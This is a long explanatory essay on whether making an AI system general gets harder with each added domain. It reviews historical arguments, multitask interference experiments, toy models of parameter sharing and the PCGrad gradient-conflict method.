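# Why generality is hard: does each domain added to an AI system cost more than the last?

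## What does it mean to say that each added domain is harder?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems do only one kind of work, such as playing chess. General-purpose AI systems, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines them, can perform a variety of tasks, such as producing text, images, video and audio or carrying out actions on a computer. People who build and study such systems have often held that it is harder to make one system good at two things than at one, and that adding a third is harder still. This claim can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning may have no bearing on the others.

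### Domains and generality

A domain is a set of tasks with its own kind of input, knowledge or measure of success, such as chess, French, images or computer code. Generality is the number of domains that one system handles well, regardless of how well it does in its best one. A chess program that beats every human but can do nothing else has almost no generality.

The boundaries between domains are partly a choice. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a huge collection of web pages, the kind of text used to train language models, into domains. Such a collection can be split in exponentially many ways, so they looked for a short list that people would find meaningful and settled on 24 topics and 24 formats. They folded mathematics into science and technology, and merged comment sections with discussion forums because the language models doing the sorting could not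 reliably tell them apart. Combining each topic with each format divides the same pages into 576 domains.

Lists of mental abilities vary in the same way. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) divide cognition into ten equally weighted domains in *A Definition of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the breadth of an educated adult). They take the domains from a theory behind human intelligence tests. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) also list ten in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, but they leave out mathematics and speed and include attention and social cognition instead. Even a single job can be hard to classify. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) gives the example of a language model that translates messages on a social media platform, where the use case could be "translation" or "social media".

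Definitions of generality also differ. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) contrasts an earlier scheme, which sorts systems into just "narrow" and "general", with the five levels in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), which are based on the breadth of tasks a system has mastered. Levels, or a simple count of domains, suit a question about adding domains one at a time. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) instead defines generality as the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met before. A system could know many domains and still handle such tasks poorly.

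### How a network learns

Most current systems of this kind are neural networks. A neural network consists of layers of simple calculating units, and each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight or parameter. During training, the network processes examples from its training data, and a formula called the loss measures how far each output is from the right one. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller. After enough examples, an image network typically detects edges and simple shapes in its early layers and combines them into faces or objects in the deeper ones.

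Developers of large models usually pretrain them on a large, broad dataset and then post-train them on narrower tasks. Either stage can mix several domains. A network that learns several domains normally uses the same parameters for all of them, so a parameter change that improves its French may make its chess worse or better.

### A general method is not a general system

A general learning method can produce systems that are each good at only one task. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, started from random play, knew only the rules, and within 24 hours reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. The same algorithm was used for all three games, but it produced a different network for each, and a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, as *Learning to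 Play* (2026) points out. A Stanford study panel made the same point in AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* (2021) about AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo, a specialized Go player produced by a general method.

A general method is one that engineers can apply afresh to each domain, while a general system handles all the domains at once. Dreamer, a later learning algorithm, is another general method. It mastered more than 150 tasks with one fixed group of settings, but *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) leaves training a single world model (an internal simulation of the environment) across domains to future work. With a general method, adding shogi means another training run that leaves the chess network unchanged, so its chess cannot get worse. The success of general methods is therefore weak evidence about what happens when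 one network has to handle every domain.

### Three claims in one statement

Suppose the makers of a system that already handles chess and French want to add computer code. Someone who calls this step harder than the last may be making an interference claim, that adding code will make the system worse at chess and French, and by more than adding French made it worse at chess.

They may instead be making a claim about effort. The finished system may lose nothing because its makers spent more on research, data and a larger network to prevent the loss. In a podcast interview quoted in the forum post *Does generality pay?*, Ben Garfinkel said that it is often easier to make two specialised systems than one that does both jobs well. For example, a program that plays one Atari game well is easier to create than a program that plays them all. Replying to the post, Garfinkel also named drawbacks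 of separate systems, such as the work of coordinating them. The Atari example compares one broad system with many narrow ones, so it doesn't show that the third game took more work than the second.

The remaining possibility is that abilities are hard to combine. A system could have all three and still fail when a job needs them together, such as a request for a chess program with instructions in French. Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties, of which eight are basic, such as memory and reasoning, and two (problem solving and social cognition) are composites. They include the composites because testing each faculty by itself doesn't show how well a system can use several together.

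A larger network may remove interference, but its makers then spend more money instead of losing performance. It may not help with composition at all.

### The marginal cost of a domain

The interference claim is the easiest to put in numbers. The marginal cost of the nth domain is the average performance lost on the first n − 1 domains when the nth joins them, with model size and data held fixed. Write Lᵢ(k) for the loss on domain i of a system trained on the first k domains. Then

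C(n) = [1/(n − 1)] × Σ [Lᵢ(n) − Lᵢ(n − 1)], summed over i = 1 to n − 1.

C(n) is positive if the new domain hurts performance on the earlier ones and negative if it helps. The progressive claim is that C(n) rises with n, which is stronger than saying that every new domain does some damage. Suppose a system makes errors on 10% of chess tests. Adding French raises this to 12%. Adding code then raises it to 13%, and raises French errors from 20% to 23%. C(n) is 2 points for French and also 2 points for code, the average of 1 and 3. Each addition does damage and the total keeps growing, but C(n) does not rise, so the progressive claim is false of this system.

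Research on continual learning, in which a network learns tasks one after another, uses a similar measure called backward transfer. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) defines it as the accuracy on each earlier task at the end of training minus the accuracy right after the network learned that task, averaged over all tasks but the last. This average combines the effects of all later tasks, so isolating the effect of one added task requires testing the network on the earlier tasks before and after adding it.

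Other ways of counting give a rising price almost automatically.

| Domains (n) | Pairs that may interact, n(n − 1)/2 | Combinations of any size, 2ⁿ − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,023 |

The third domain adds 2 pairs and 4 combinations of domains, and the tenth adds 9 pairs and 512 combinations. An engineer who has to check every pair therefore has more to do with each added domain, even if no domain harms another. The totals also depend on how the domains are divided. The same web pages give 276 pairs when divided into 24 topics and 165,600 when divided into 576 crossed domains.

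Interference need not grow in the same way, because the tenth domain's nine new pairs are spread over nine earlier domains, one each. If each new domain harmed every earlier domain by the same fixed amount, C(n) would stay flat. For C(n) to rise, the harm per pair has to grow as domains are added, or three or more domains have to interfere in ways that don't show up when they are tested in pairs.

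There is some evidence that results for pairs of tasks help to predict results for larger groups. In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) trained a network on each of the 31 possible combinations of five vision tasks, such as estimating depth and finding edges. Simple averages of the results for pairs were a good guide to how larger groups would do. In *Task Grouping for Automated Multi-Task Machine Learning via Task Affinity Prediction* (2023), the average gain across pairs helped to predict a group's result on every benchmark, but was not sufficient by itself.

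### What a fair test has to control

When model size and data are held fixed, "data" can mean either the total number of examples or the number per domain, and the choice affects the result. If the total is fixed and split equally among domains, adding the second domain removes half of the first one's examples, adding the third removes a third of each earlier domain's examples, and adding the tenth removes only a tenth. Early additions will therefore tend to look harder than late ones, whatever the domains are. If the number per domain is fixed, the total grows with each addition and the network becomes smaller relative to what it has to learn, which tends to make later additions look harder.

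Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022) separated these influences in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*. They compared a multilingual translation model's loss on one language pair with the loss of a model trained on that pair alone, and expressed the difference as a fraction of the single-pair model's loss. To isolate the effect of the number of languages, they kept the English–Spanish examples fixed and spread a total of 15.2 million other examples over 1, 4 or 14 other languages. More languages helped slightly when Spanish had few examples, and otherwise made little difference. The size of the model, the amount of data for the language in question, and that language's share of the total did matter.

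The effect of adding domains can reverse as a model gets larger. For a language pair with 15 million examples, a fifth of all the training data, Shaham and colleagues found severe interference in models with 11 million and 44 million parameters, none at 176 million, and a clear gain from the other languages at 705 million. The progressive claim could therefore hold for a small model and fail for a larger one trained on the same domains.

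Training order can matter as much. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a small network on 20 versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. Average accuracy was 83% when they shuffled all the examples together and 53% when they trained on the versions one after another. With five passes over the data instead of one, the figures were 89% and 43%. A study that adds domains in sequence may therefore mostly measure how much the system forgets of the earlier ones.

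The answer also depends on the baseline. Standley and colleagues compared their smaller multi-task networks with two sets of specialists, one with each specialist as large as the shared network and one with all the specialists combined only that large. The figures are the average change in performance from sharing.

| Tasks in one network | Against full-size specialists | Against specialists of equal total size |
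|---|---|---|
| 2 | −7.56% | −1.15% |
| 3 | −7.23% | +4.23% |
| 4 | −10.69% | +4.86% |
| 5 | −19.00% | +0.34% |

The same four-task networks are about 11% worse than full-size specialists but about 5% better than a set of small specialists with the same total computing budget. Full-size specialists are the right baseline for testing the interference claim, that a network performs worse when it takes on more domains. The equal-total comparison is useful to a buyer deciding whether to spend a fixed computing budget on one shared network or several small ones.

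### Generality as a multitask learning problem

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that AI testing should drop the notion of intelligence and measure generality directly. They observe that scores on puzzle benchmarks meant to capture intelligence are a poor guide to which models people prefer or which do well on practical tasks. In their definition, the generality of a model M is its expected performance over an environment of tasks Q:

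E(M) = the average of f(t) over tasks t drawn from Q,

where f(t) is the model's score on task t, between 0 and 1. Generality is then best understood, they say, as a multitask learning problem, the problem of training one model to do well across many tasks. The progressive claim fits this frame easily: widen Q by one domain at a time and watch the scores on the tasks that were already in it.

Dhar and colleagues argue mainly from a thought experiment in which three engineers each build a robot for handball, badminton and polo. The first trains for average performance over all three sports and succeeds. The second decides that only handball and badminton matter, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind all three and fails, because the sports require incompatible adjustments. They conclude that one can pursue generality without assuming a fixed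 list of tasks or a hidden trait. That seems right, but the successful robot also has to cope with the incompatible adjustments. The thought experiment assumes that it does, so it doesn't answer the interference claim, which gives a reason to doubt that one network can.

They also offer a theorem that testing a model on n independent tasks, instead of one, cuts the error in the estimate of its average performance by a factor of about √n. Nine tasks would make the estimate three times as precise. The result assumes that tasks are independent draws from one distribution, which hand-picked domains like chess and French are not. More importantly, it concerns how precisely testers know the average, not how high it is. A model could get worse at everything with each new domain, and the estimate of its average would still become more precise.

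Dhar and colleagues address the objection that nobody needs generality where a specialised system works well. They argue that narrow systems are often brittle, redundant and difficult to maintain when the work changes. That is a reason to want breadth even if it takes more effort, but they do not estimate how much more.

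## Who has argued that combining abilities is the hard part, and do their arguments hold?

Writers on AI argued that breadth is the hard part long before anyone could train one large network on many domains and measure the loss. Most of their arguments are about effort or about combining abilities, and few include numbers. Some make predictions, and enough time has passed to check a few.

### The first-step fallacy

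In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and that machines would soon handle as wide a range of problems as human minds do. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, thirty years later than Simon had predicted, but it could not play checkers.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked forecasts of this kind for decades. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he credits the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with naming the mistake behind them, the first-step fallacy. People commit it when they treat a limited early success as the start of a path that leads all the way to the goal, though the success gives them no reason to think the path goes that far.

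The reasoning is sound, but it shows only that success at chess is poor evidence that the same program will manage French. It doesn't show that French is harder to add than chess was to build, or that a different method would fail at the same point. Dreyfus argued that researchers of the 1960s had built their programs out of explicit features, rules and representations, and had adopted a mistaken philosophy of mind in doing so. The systems that now translate, write code and hold conversations learned from data instead. Their success doesn't undermine his diagnosis of the older programs, but it is evidence against treating the failure of those programs as a forecast for AI in general.

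Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves made a more specific case in a 2011 magazine article. They noted that a chess program cannot use its skill to play other games, and that a medical program with extensive knowledge of anatomy cannot work out that a tightrope walker must have good balance. They expected a "complexity brake" to slow progress. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarises this as the idea that the more researchers understand, the more complicated the next level becomes. In an example repeated in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, Allen and Greaves also argued that a diagram of a bird's parts is not enough to simulate its flight, because one has to know how everything functions together.

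The complexity brake comes closer than Dreyfus's argument does to the idea that each step takes more effort than the last, but it is unmeasured. AI Impacts objected that Allen gives only qualitative statements about the pace of brain science and AI, which nobody can turn into a date. In a forum discussion of the article, *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule*, one reader replied that by the time a program could make the tightrope inference, human-level AI would probably not be far off. Language models now make that inference easily. Their developers trained a network on text that contained both medical and circus knowledge, without first having to work out how the two fit together, so a brake on human understanding did not stop them.

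### Components that work only together

Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, note that AI researchers can think of reasonable tests for a finished human-level system, such as getting through university as a student would, but cannot agree on a test for being halfway there. Goertzel and Wigmore suggest that intelligence depends on cognitive synergy, meaning that several components, such as different memory systems with their own ways of learning, have to help one another. In their simplified example, a human-level system needs 10 components. With 8 it is badly impaired, and with 6 or 7 it can hardly do anything. They don't claim that anyone has a list of the necessary components, and they expect that many different sets would work.

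They then add a stronger assumption, "tricky" cognitive synergy. They suppose that for any given task, there is a much simpler program that does it better than 6 of the 10 components could. They offer two possible reasons. Parts meant to work together may be harder to build than stand-alone parts, and may also have to be more complicated, since each must handle the other parts as well as its own problems. This fits their experience with OpenCog, their own attempt at a general system, where preparing a process for tight integration usually took more work than preparing a similar one to run alone.

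The OpenCog report is the best evidence in the essay, and it supports the claim about effort. But it comes from one project, includes no count of hours, and concerns parts that engineers design by hand and then connect.

The next step in the argument is weaker. Goertzel and Wigmore infer that a narrow program will beat a partly complete general system on any test, so poor intermediate results are little evidence of whether a project is on the right path. For a test with a single task, this nearly repeats their assumption. Neither of their two reasons establishes it, because six hard-to-build components might still manage a task that no simple program can. For a test with many tasks, the inference fails because a different narrow program might win each task. Someone who entered narrow programs in a contest of fifty unannounced tasks would need fifty of them and a way to choose among them,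 which together would make a fairly general system.

Russell Wallace made much the same point in an email exchange that Goertzel posted below the essay. He argued that because the G in AGI stands for general, only a compound test of many tasks can measure progress. Goertzel answered that the winner would then depend on how the testers weighted the tasks. That is true unless one system leads on every task.

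Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, doubts that there is a set of components that must all be in place before anything works, since evolution has trouble producing systems of that kind. He expects partial versions of general intelligence to be useful on their own, with human help and narrow programs filling the gaps. Tom Michael, a neuropsychological assessor, described mixed evidence from brain injury in a comment on Goertzel and Wigmore's essay. Damage to any of several areas can impair working memory, as one would expect if those areas have to work together, but some rarer symptoms may come from damage to one small area.

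Later events support Tomasik here. Language models were useful for translation and summarising well before they could do most of what they do now, and more general versions kept replacing special-purpose programs. Goertzel and Wigmore gave reading a story and answering questions about it as one example of a test that a narrow program might "game", but broadly trained language models became the best systems at that task.

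Even if the synergy hypothesis were true, it would not show that each added domain is harder to add than the last. Its components are faculties such as memory, and the same faculties could serve many domains. A team might struggle for years to get the tenth component working and then find that chess, French and computer code all take little extra work.

### Connecting narrow modules

Tomasik wrote in the 2010s that AI researchers had made good progress on narrow abilities such as recognising images. He thought they had made less progress on connecting those abilities in an agent that can work out which one to use, and when, to pursue a larger goal.

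Tomasik supports this by comparing games with the real world. A Go program can see the whole board and consider every legal move, whereas outside games much of the situation is hidden and the possible actions are practically unlimited. There are more strings of letters shorter than 50 characters than atoms in the observable universe, and printing a string is only one kind of action. An agent there has to plan at several levels of detail, for example by deciding to take a trip before deciding which form to fill in. Tomasik did not think developers could overcome these problems by scaling up existing methods.

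That approach got further than Tomasik expected. A language model can explain a diagnosis in French because training on text produced both abilities in the same parameters, without anyone connecting a medicine module to a translation module. Choosing between the abilities is part of the calculation that produces the answer. Abilities that a single network can learn together therefore need much less work to connect. Tomasik's problem remains for systems assembled from separately trained models, where errors can also build up from one module to the next.

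### Many tools or one method

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that general intelligence has a simple core. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he argues that being smart consists mainly of having many tools, none of them fully general. Most of the value of what people learn at school or at work, and of what gives one company an edge over another, comes from many specific things. Innovation follows the same pattern, with many small improvements and few big ones. Hanson sees no reason for intelligence to be an exception. If it had 10 pieces, each would be large and finding one would be a breakthrough, but if it has 100,000, progress will be slow and steady. He thinks people expect a simple core because they picture intelligence as what a great mathematician has, and mathematics rewards simple and powerful ideas. He separately estimates that human-level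 AI is probably at least a century away, based on how much progress AI researchers report in their own areas.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had debated Hanson on these questions since 2008, drew the opposite lesson from game-playing systems. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, he points out that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, had a simpler design than its predecessor. It reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself, without using any human games. It did not need centuries of accumulated Go knowledge, the kind of specific detail that Hanson considers most valuable. Yudkowsky had also been impressed that one program design learned dozens of Atari video games without changes for each game.

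Tomasik replied that few people had tried hard to write programs for those Atari games, and that when Microsoft researchers later concentrated on *Ms. Pac-Man* alone, they beat the general design. Hanson replied that software engineers already had many simple general tools, such as sorting and linear regression, that AlphaGo Zero was one more, and that most real problems still take complicated combinations of them. Both replies have some merit, because a general method that trains a new network for each game is not yet a general system.

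In the discussion that followed, however, Hanson agreed that it would be relevant evidence if AI systems gained ability over the long run without becoming more complex. Language models have supplied a good deal of such evidence. Successive models have handled more kinds of task while keeping broadly the same network design and the same basic exercise of predicting text. A retrospective, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, sides with Yudkowsky in a related dispute about Cyc, a long project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Modern language models work without it. Developers still collect data and design practice tasks for particular domains, though, so some of Hanson's many small pieces have moved from the program into its training.

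*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, an exploratory forum essay, states the disagreement more precisely as two hypotheses. The compact hypothesis is that some efficient problem-solving methods work across real-world domains and are not themselves bundles of narrower methods. If so, getting better at prediction in one domain should help in many others. The ensemble hypothesis is that general intelligence consists of many narrow problem-solvers and something that selects, creates and combines them, in which case a system mostly has to learn each domain separately.

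*Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, from the If Anyone Builds It online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares two drivers. Alice, who has just moved to a new town, memorises a route to each place she needs, while Beth studies a map. If each route takes Alice an hour to learn and the map takes Beth five hours, Alice is ahead for the first four destinations. Beth is ahead from the sixth onward, and each further destination takes her almost no time. The time per destination stays the same for Alice and falls for Beth, so even the ensemble hypothesis doesn't imply that each domain takes more work to add than the last. The work per domain would rise only if the narrow solvers interfered with one another, or if the work of combining them grew faster than their number.

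The human brain does not clearly fit either hypothesis. *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* leans toward the ensemble hypothesis, citing people who can't recognise faces after damage to one brain region but can still tell objects apart, and the much rarer people who have the reverse problem. At six months, babies tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but by nine months they do better with human faces, so this skill becomes narrower with experience. But in people born blind, the region that normally handles vision takes on other work, such as reading braille. One flexible learning process may therefore produce many specialised parts. The essay allows for a general problem-solver that could create narrow ones as it needs them, in which case the two hypotheses differ little.

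### Special cases and learning on the job

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks the difficulty lies in moving from a controlled setting to an open one. In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that unless engineers carefully limit where a system operates, it will meet a long tail of special cases that take decades to find and fix. Roads have blizzards, tumbleweeds and sheets of styrofoam, whereas only certain pieces can ever be on a chessboard. Human drivers handle these surprises using knowledge that has nothing to do with driving. A system without that knowledge needs training for every case, and Brooks calls each fix "AI-complete", roughly meaning that it would require a more powerful AI than the one it is supposed to produce.

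This argument is about how hard it is to finish one domain, not how hard it is to add a second. If anything, it favours breadth, because a car that knew about weather, packaging and plants would need fewer special fixes to drive well. Brooks instead recommends restricting where AI systems operate, and the driverless taxis that now carry passengers in several American cities do keep to limited service areas. Their success shows that engineers can cover many special cases within a large but limited area, but it is weaker evidence about how such systems would perform without those limits.

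The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a related argument about where training data comes from. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 conversation with Cotra, he says that a system can learn to handle unusual cases, but that much of this learning has to happen inside real organisations doing real tasks. A travel-booking agent has to learn from mistakes it makes on real bookings, and people are reluctant to let it practise on theirs. Narayanan adds that the consequences of errors matter as much as the supply of data. He found report-writing research tools more useful than shopping agents, because a flawed report does less damage than a wrong purchase.

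If he is right, each new application needs its own slow, real-world practice. The amount wouldn't necessarily grow from one application to the next, but it wouldn't shrink much either. Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI, replies that practice in domains where it is easy to get may carry over to domains where it is hard to get. She imagines, for example, that 10 million attempts at video games might cut the real-world examples needed to learn a lawyer's job from 10 million to 10,000. They therefore disagree about the size of positive transfer, which experiments can measure.

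Narayanan also tells Cotra what would change his mind. He says it would be a big shift if a general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026, sending emails and booking flights well enough that he would want to use it. Companies have since released assistants that do these things, which makes the strong form of his argument harder to defend. But these products are an imperfect test, because companies can also improve them using records from real customers, which is the kind of learning Narayanan says is necessary. In the same conversation, he suggests a cleaner test, which is whether developers can produce a real-world skill, such as driving or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, almost entirely in a laboratory.

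### A model in which the specialist wins

In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong (2014) makes one of the few numerical arguments in this debate. Armstrong notes that AI had by then made great progress in narrow areas but very little in general intelligence, and asks whether generality might be a poor investment. His model has three abilities (social, spatial and scientific), each scored from 0 to 100. A system's power is the product of the three scores, so a very low score on any of them greatly reduces it. This seems to favour generalists, but Armstrong then supposes that the first three systems in this table take equal effort to build.

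| System (social, spatial, scientific) | Sum of abilities | Power (product) |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 10, 10) | 30 | 1,000 |
| (20, 20, 5) | 45 | 2,000 |
| (100, 5, 5) | 110 | 2,500 |
| Two specialists joined: (21, 21, 5) | 47 | 2,205 |

The extreme specialist is two and a half times as powerful as the generalist, so a builder with a fixed amount of effort to spend should choose it. This result depends entirely on the assumption that both take equal effort to build. If every point of ability took the same effort, a builder who could add 30 points in total could make a generalist with abilities of (10, 10, 10) and a power of 1,000, or a specialist such as (20, 5, 5) with a power of 500. For a fixed sum, the product is largest when the abilities are equal.

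The three systems can take equal effort to build only if high scores take very little extra effort. Suppose that the effort for the three abilities simply adds up, and that a score of 5 takes 1 unit of effort and a score of 10 takes 2. The generalist then takes 6 units. For the other two systems to take 6 as well, a score of 20 has to take 2.5 units and a score of 100 has to take 4. Each point between 5 and 10 then takes 0.2 units, but each point between 20 and 100 takes less than 0.02. Most skills seem to follow the opposite pattern, with the last improvements taking the most effort.

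Armstrong's main defence is that the cost of combining abilities may not equal the sum of their separate costs. Improving the spatial ability of a socially gifted system might upset a delicate balance and damage its social ability. The model assumes this kind of interference and shows what would follow from it, but gives no independent reason to believe it occurs.

The last row is about joining specialists. Armstrong imagines that combining (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5) into one system yields only (21, 21, 5), with a power of 2,205, compared with 2,500 for either specialist alone. A perfect join would give (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000. But the 21s are invented, and raising them to just 23 would give the joined system a power of 2,645, more than either specialist has. A builder would still have to build two specialists to get there.

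Under the product rule, a specialist also gains more from improving its weak abilities than its strong one. Raising the social score of (100, 5, 5) by one point adds 25 to its power, while raising either weak ability by one point adds 500. The next investment should therefore go into a weak ability, unless raising it by a point takes twenty times as many resources. Armstrong partly allows for this, suggesting that the most effective and dangerous AI might have a bare minimum of general ability and an overwhelming advantage in one narrow area.

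Wei Dai, a computer scientist who took part in the discussion, used evolution to argue that if specialists were so much more effective, species with specialised minds should have filled the niches that people now fill as chemical engineers and programmers. Instead, a fairly general animal learned to do all of those jobs. Armstrong answered that humans are poor general intelligences by any objective measure, and that a minimum of understanding and planning may be enough to achieve a lot. He concedes a good deal here, because if he is right, a modest amount of generality was enough to open up thousands of specialities. His opening argument, that decades of narrow progress should lower one's estimate of general systems, is also weaker now, because by the same reasoning the arrival of language models should raise it again.

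### The case for specialisation in 2026

More recently, and from within machine learning, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argued in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that researchers should stop aiming at general intelligence. They point out that humans are specialists, who seem general only because they cannot see what they are unable to do. Even the best human chess player is weak compared with an ordinary chess program. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues think different AIs should specialize in different tasks, such as folding proteins and folding laundry.

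Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected to the claim about humans. They said that it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that time and memory are always limited, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That is correct, but it makes the dispute partly about what "general" means, because most people who use the word would apply it to a system that could do everything humans can.

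Their positive case rests largely on limited resources. A system that spreads a fixed amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has nothing left for each one, so it cannot excel at every conceivable task. The argument is much weaker for a system with ten tasks. If the tasks share nothing, dividing a fixed amount of energy is like dividing a fixed stock of training examples. The early additions take the most from each earlier task, which is the reverse of the progressive claim that each addition takes more than the last. And when tasks have something in common, as French and Spanish do, the same resources can serve both.

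Goldfeder and colleagues also cite negative transfer, in which tasks compete for a network's capacity or pull its parameters in conflicting directions. Their main example of the benefits of focus is AlphaFold, which was designed specifically to predict protein structures and did so far better than earlier systems. AlphaFold shows that a specialized system can excel. Showing that breadth would have made it worse would require training a system of the same size on proteins and other domains and comparing the two, and they cite no such comparison.

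They also add a large exception. A system that folds both proteins and laundry might match the specialist, they write, if it "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending each kind of input to a different group of parameters. Some large language models already do this, and to a user each is still one system that does many things. With this exception, the argument is about how to build a general system rather than whether to build one. Their own goal, an AI that quickly learns any useful task, also depends on general knowledge that carries over between domains.

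### What the no-free-lunch theorem assumes

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem covers methods that search for good values of an unknown function by checking one point after another, without repeating any. It shows that all such methods do equally well after the same number of checks, if their performance is averaged over all possible functions on a finite set of points, with each function weighted equally. This result is narrower than the common summary that no single method is best for every problem.

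An example with three boxes shows why. Each box either holds a prize or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. Someone who opens two boxes finds at least one prize in six of the eight, whichever boxes they choose, even if they use the first result to pick the second. The contents of one box carry no information about the others, because every arrangement counts equally.

Now suppose there are always exactly two prizes, always in neighbouring boxes. Only two arrangements remain, and the middle box holds a prize in both. A searcher who opens the middle box first always finds a prize on the first try, while one who starts at the left end does so half the time. One method is now better than another because it fits the pattern in where the prizes are.

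The real world has many patterns. Nearby points in a photograph tend to have similar colours, objects persist from one moment to the next, and the same arithmetic applies to chemistry and bookkeeping. But almost all of the functions the theorem averages over have no pattern and look like random noise. No customer wants a system that predicts noise, and a specialist couldn't predict it either.

Armstrong had already called such theorems uninteresting because an AI needs to perform well only in most environments, not in all. Even that standard is too demanding, since most environments in the mathematical sense are noise. The compact hypothesis requires only a method that works across the domains that actually occur, and the theorem does not rule out such a method.

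Goldfeder and colleagues are right that any learning method needs assumptions about its problems. But a broad assumption, such as that simple explanations are more likely than complicated ones, may help with both proteins and laundry. The theorem also compares methods over all possible problems at once, regardless of how many domains a system already handles, so it doesn't show how much more effort a second or tenth domain would take. That effort depends on how much the particular domains have in common and on what happens inside a network that learns them together.

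## Why can learning a second domain damage the first, and when does it help?

Training a network on one domain can harm or help its performance on another because the domains share the network's parameters. A hypothetical network with a single parameter is enough to show how each can happen.

### One parameter, several tasks

Call the parameter w, and suppose task i has a target value tᵢ for it. The loss on that task is (w − tᵢ)². A network that learns only one task can set w to that task's target, so its loss is zero. A network that learns several tasks with equal weight minimizes its average loss by setting w to the mean of the targets, and the average loss is then the variance of the targets.

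| Targets | Best w | Loss on each task | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, −1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 |
| 1, −1, 5 | 1.67 | 0.44, 7.11, 11.11 | 6.22 |

Adding a task with target 0 lowers the average loss from 1 to 2/3, but only because the new task is easy. Neither earlier task improves, and the marginal cost C(n), which counts only losses on earlier tasks, is zero. Adding a task with target 5 has a marginal cost of about 2.8, even though the loss on the task with target 1 falls. Both additions bring the total to three tasks, so the difference comes entirely from how the new task relates to the old ones.

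Adding a second target of −1 to the first target of 1 had a marginal cost of 1, so the progressive claim is true if the third target is 5 and false if it is 0. If targets are drawn independently from one distribution with variance σ², the expected loss on each task is σ²(1 − 1/n), so the expected marginal cost C(n) is σ²/(n(n − 1)). This is σ²/2 for the second task, σ²/6 for the third and σ²/90 for the tenth. It falls because each new target moves the mean less, on average, than the one before. The marginal cost keeps rising in this model only if later targets are increasingly unusual.

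A second parameter removes the conflict between the targets 1 and −1, as long as the input shows which task is which. One parameter goes to 1, the other goes to −1, and both losses are zero. If a task with target 5 is then added, the best arrangement gives it its own parameter and makes the first two tasks share the other, which raises their losses from 0 to 1 each. Having too few parameters can therefore make the third task do more damage than the second, which is the pattern the progressive claim describes, though here one more parameter would remove the damage.

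### Conflicting gradients

Nobody can read off the targets in a real network with billions of parameters, but researchers can measure the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. Training takes a small step in the opposite direction. A step of size η against task i's gradient gᵢ changes the loss on task j by about −η gᵢ·gⱼ, where the dot product gᵢ·gⱼ multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. When the dot product is negative, a step that helps one task hurts the other, and *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) calls the gradients conflicting.

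With targets 1 and −1, the gradients conflict only while w is between the two. At w = 3, reducing w helps both tasks. Two domains can therefore help each other early in training and conflict later.

Yu and colleagues point out that even when tasks' gradients conflict, a small enough step along the summed gradient still lowers the summed loss. They attribute the harm to a "tragic triad" of conditions occurring together: the gradients conflict, one is much larger and dominates the sum, and the loss has high curvature, meaning that its slope changes quickly. A step then helps the dominant task less than its gradient predicts and hurts the other task more.

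Their remedy, PCGrad, changes the gradients before the step. If gᵢ·gⱼ is negative, it replaces gᵢ with

gᵢ − (gᵢ·gⱼ / ‖gⱼ‖²) gⱼ,

where ‖gⱼ‖² is the squared length of gⱼ. This removes the part of gᵢ that points against gⱼ. PCGrad does the same for gⱼ and adds the results.

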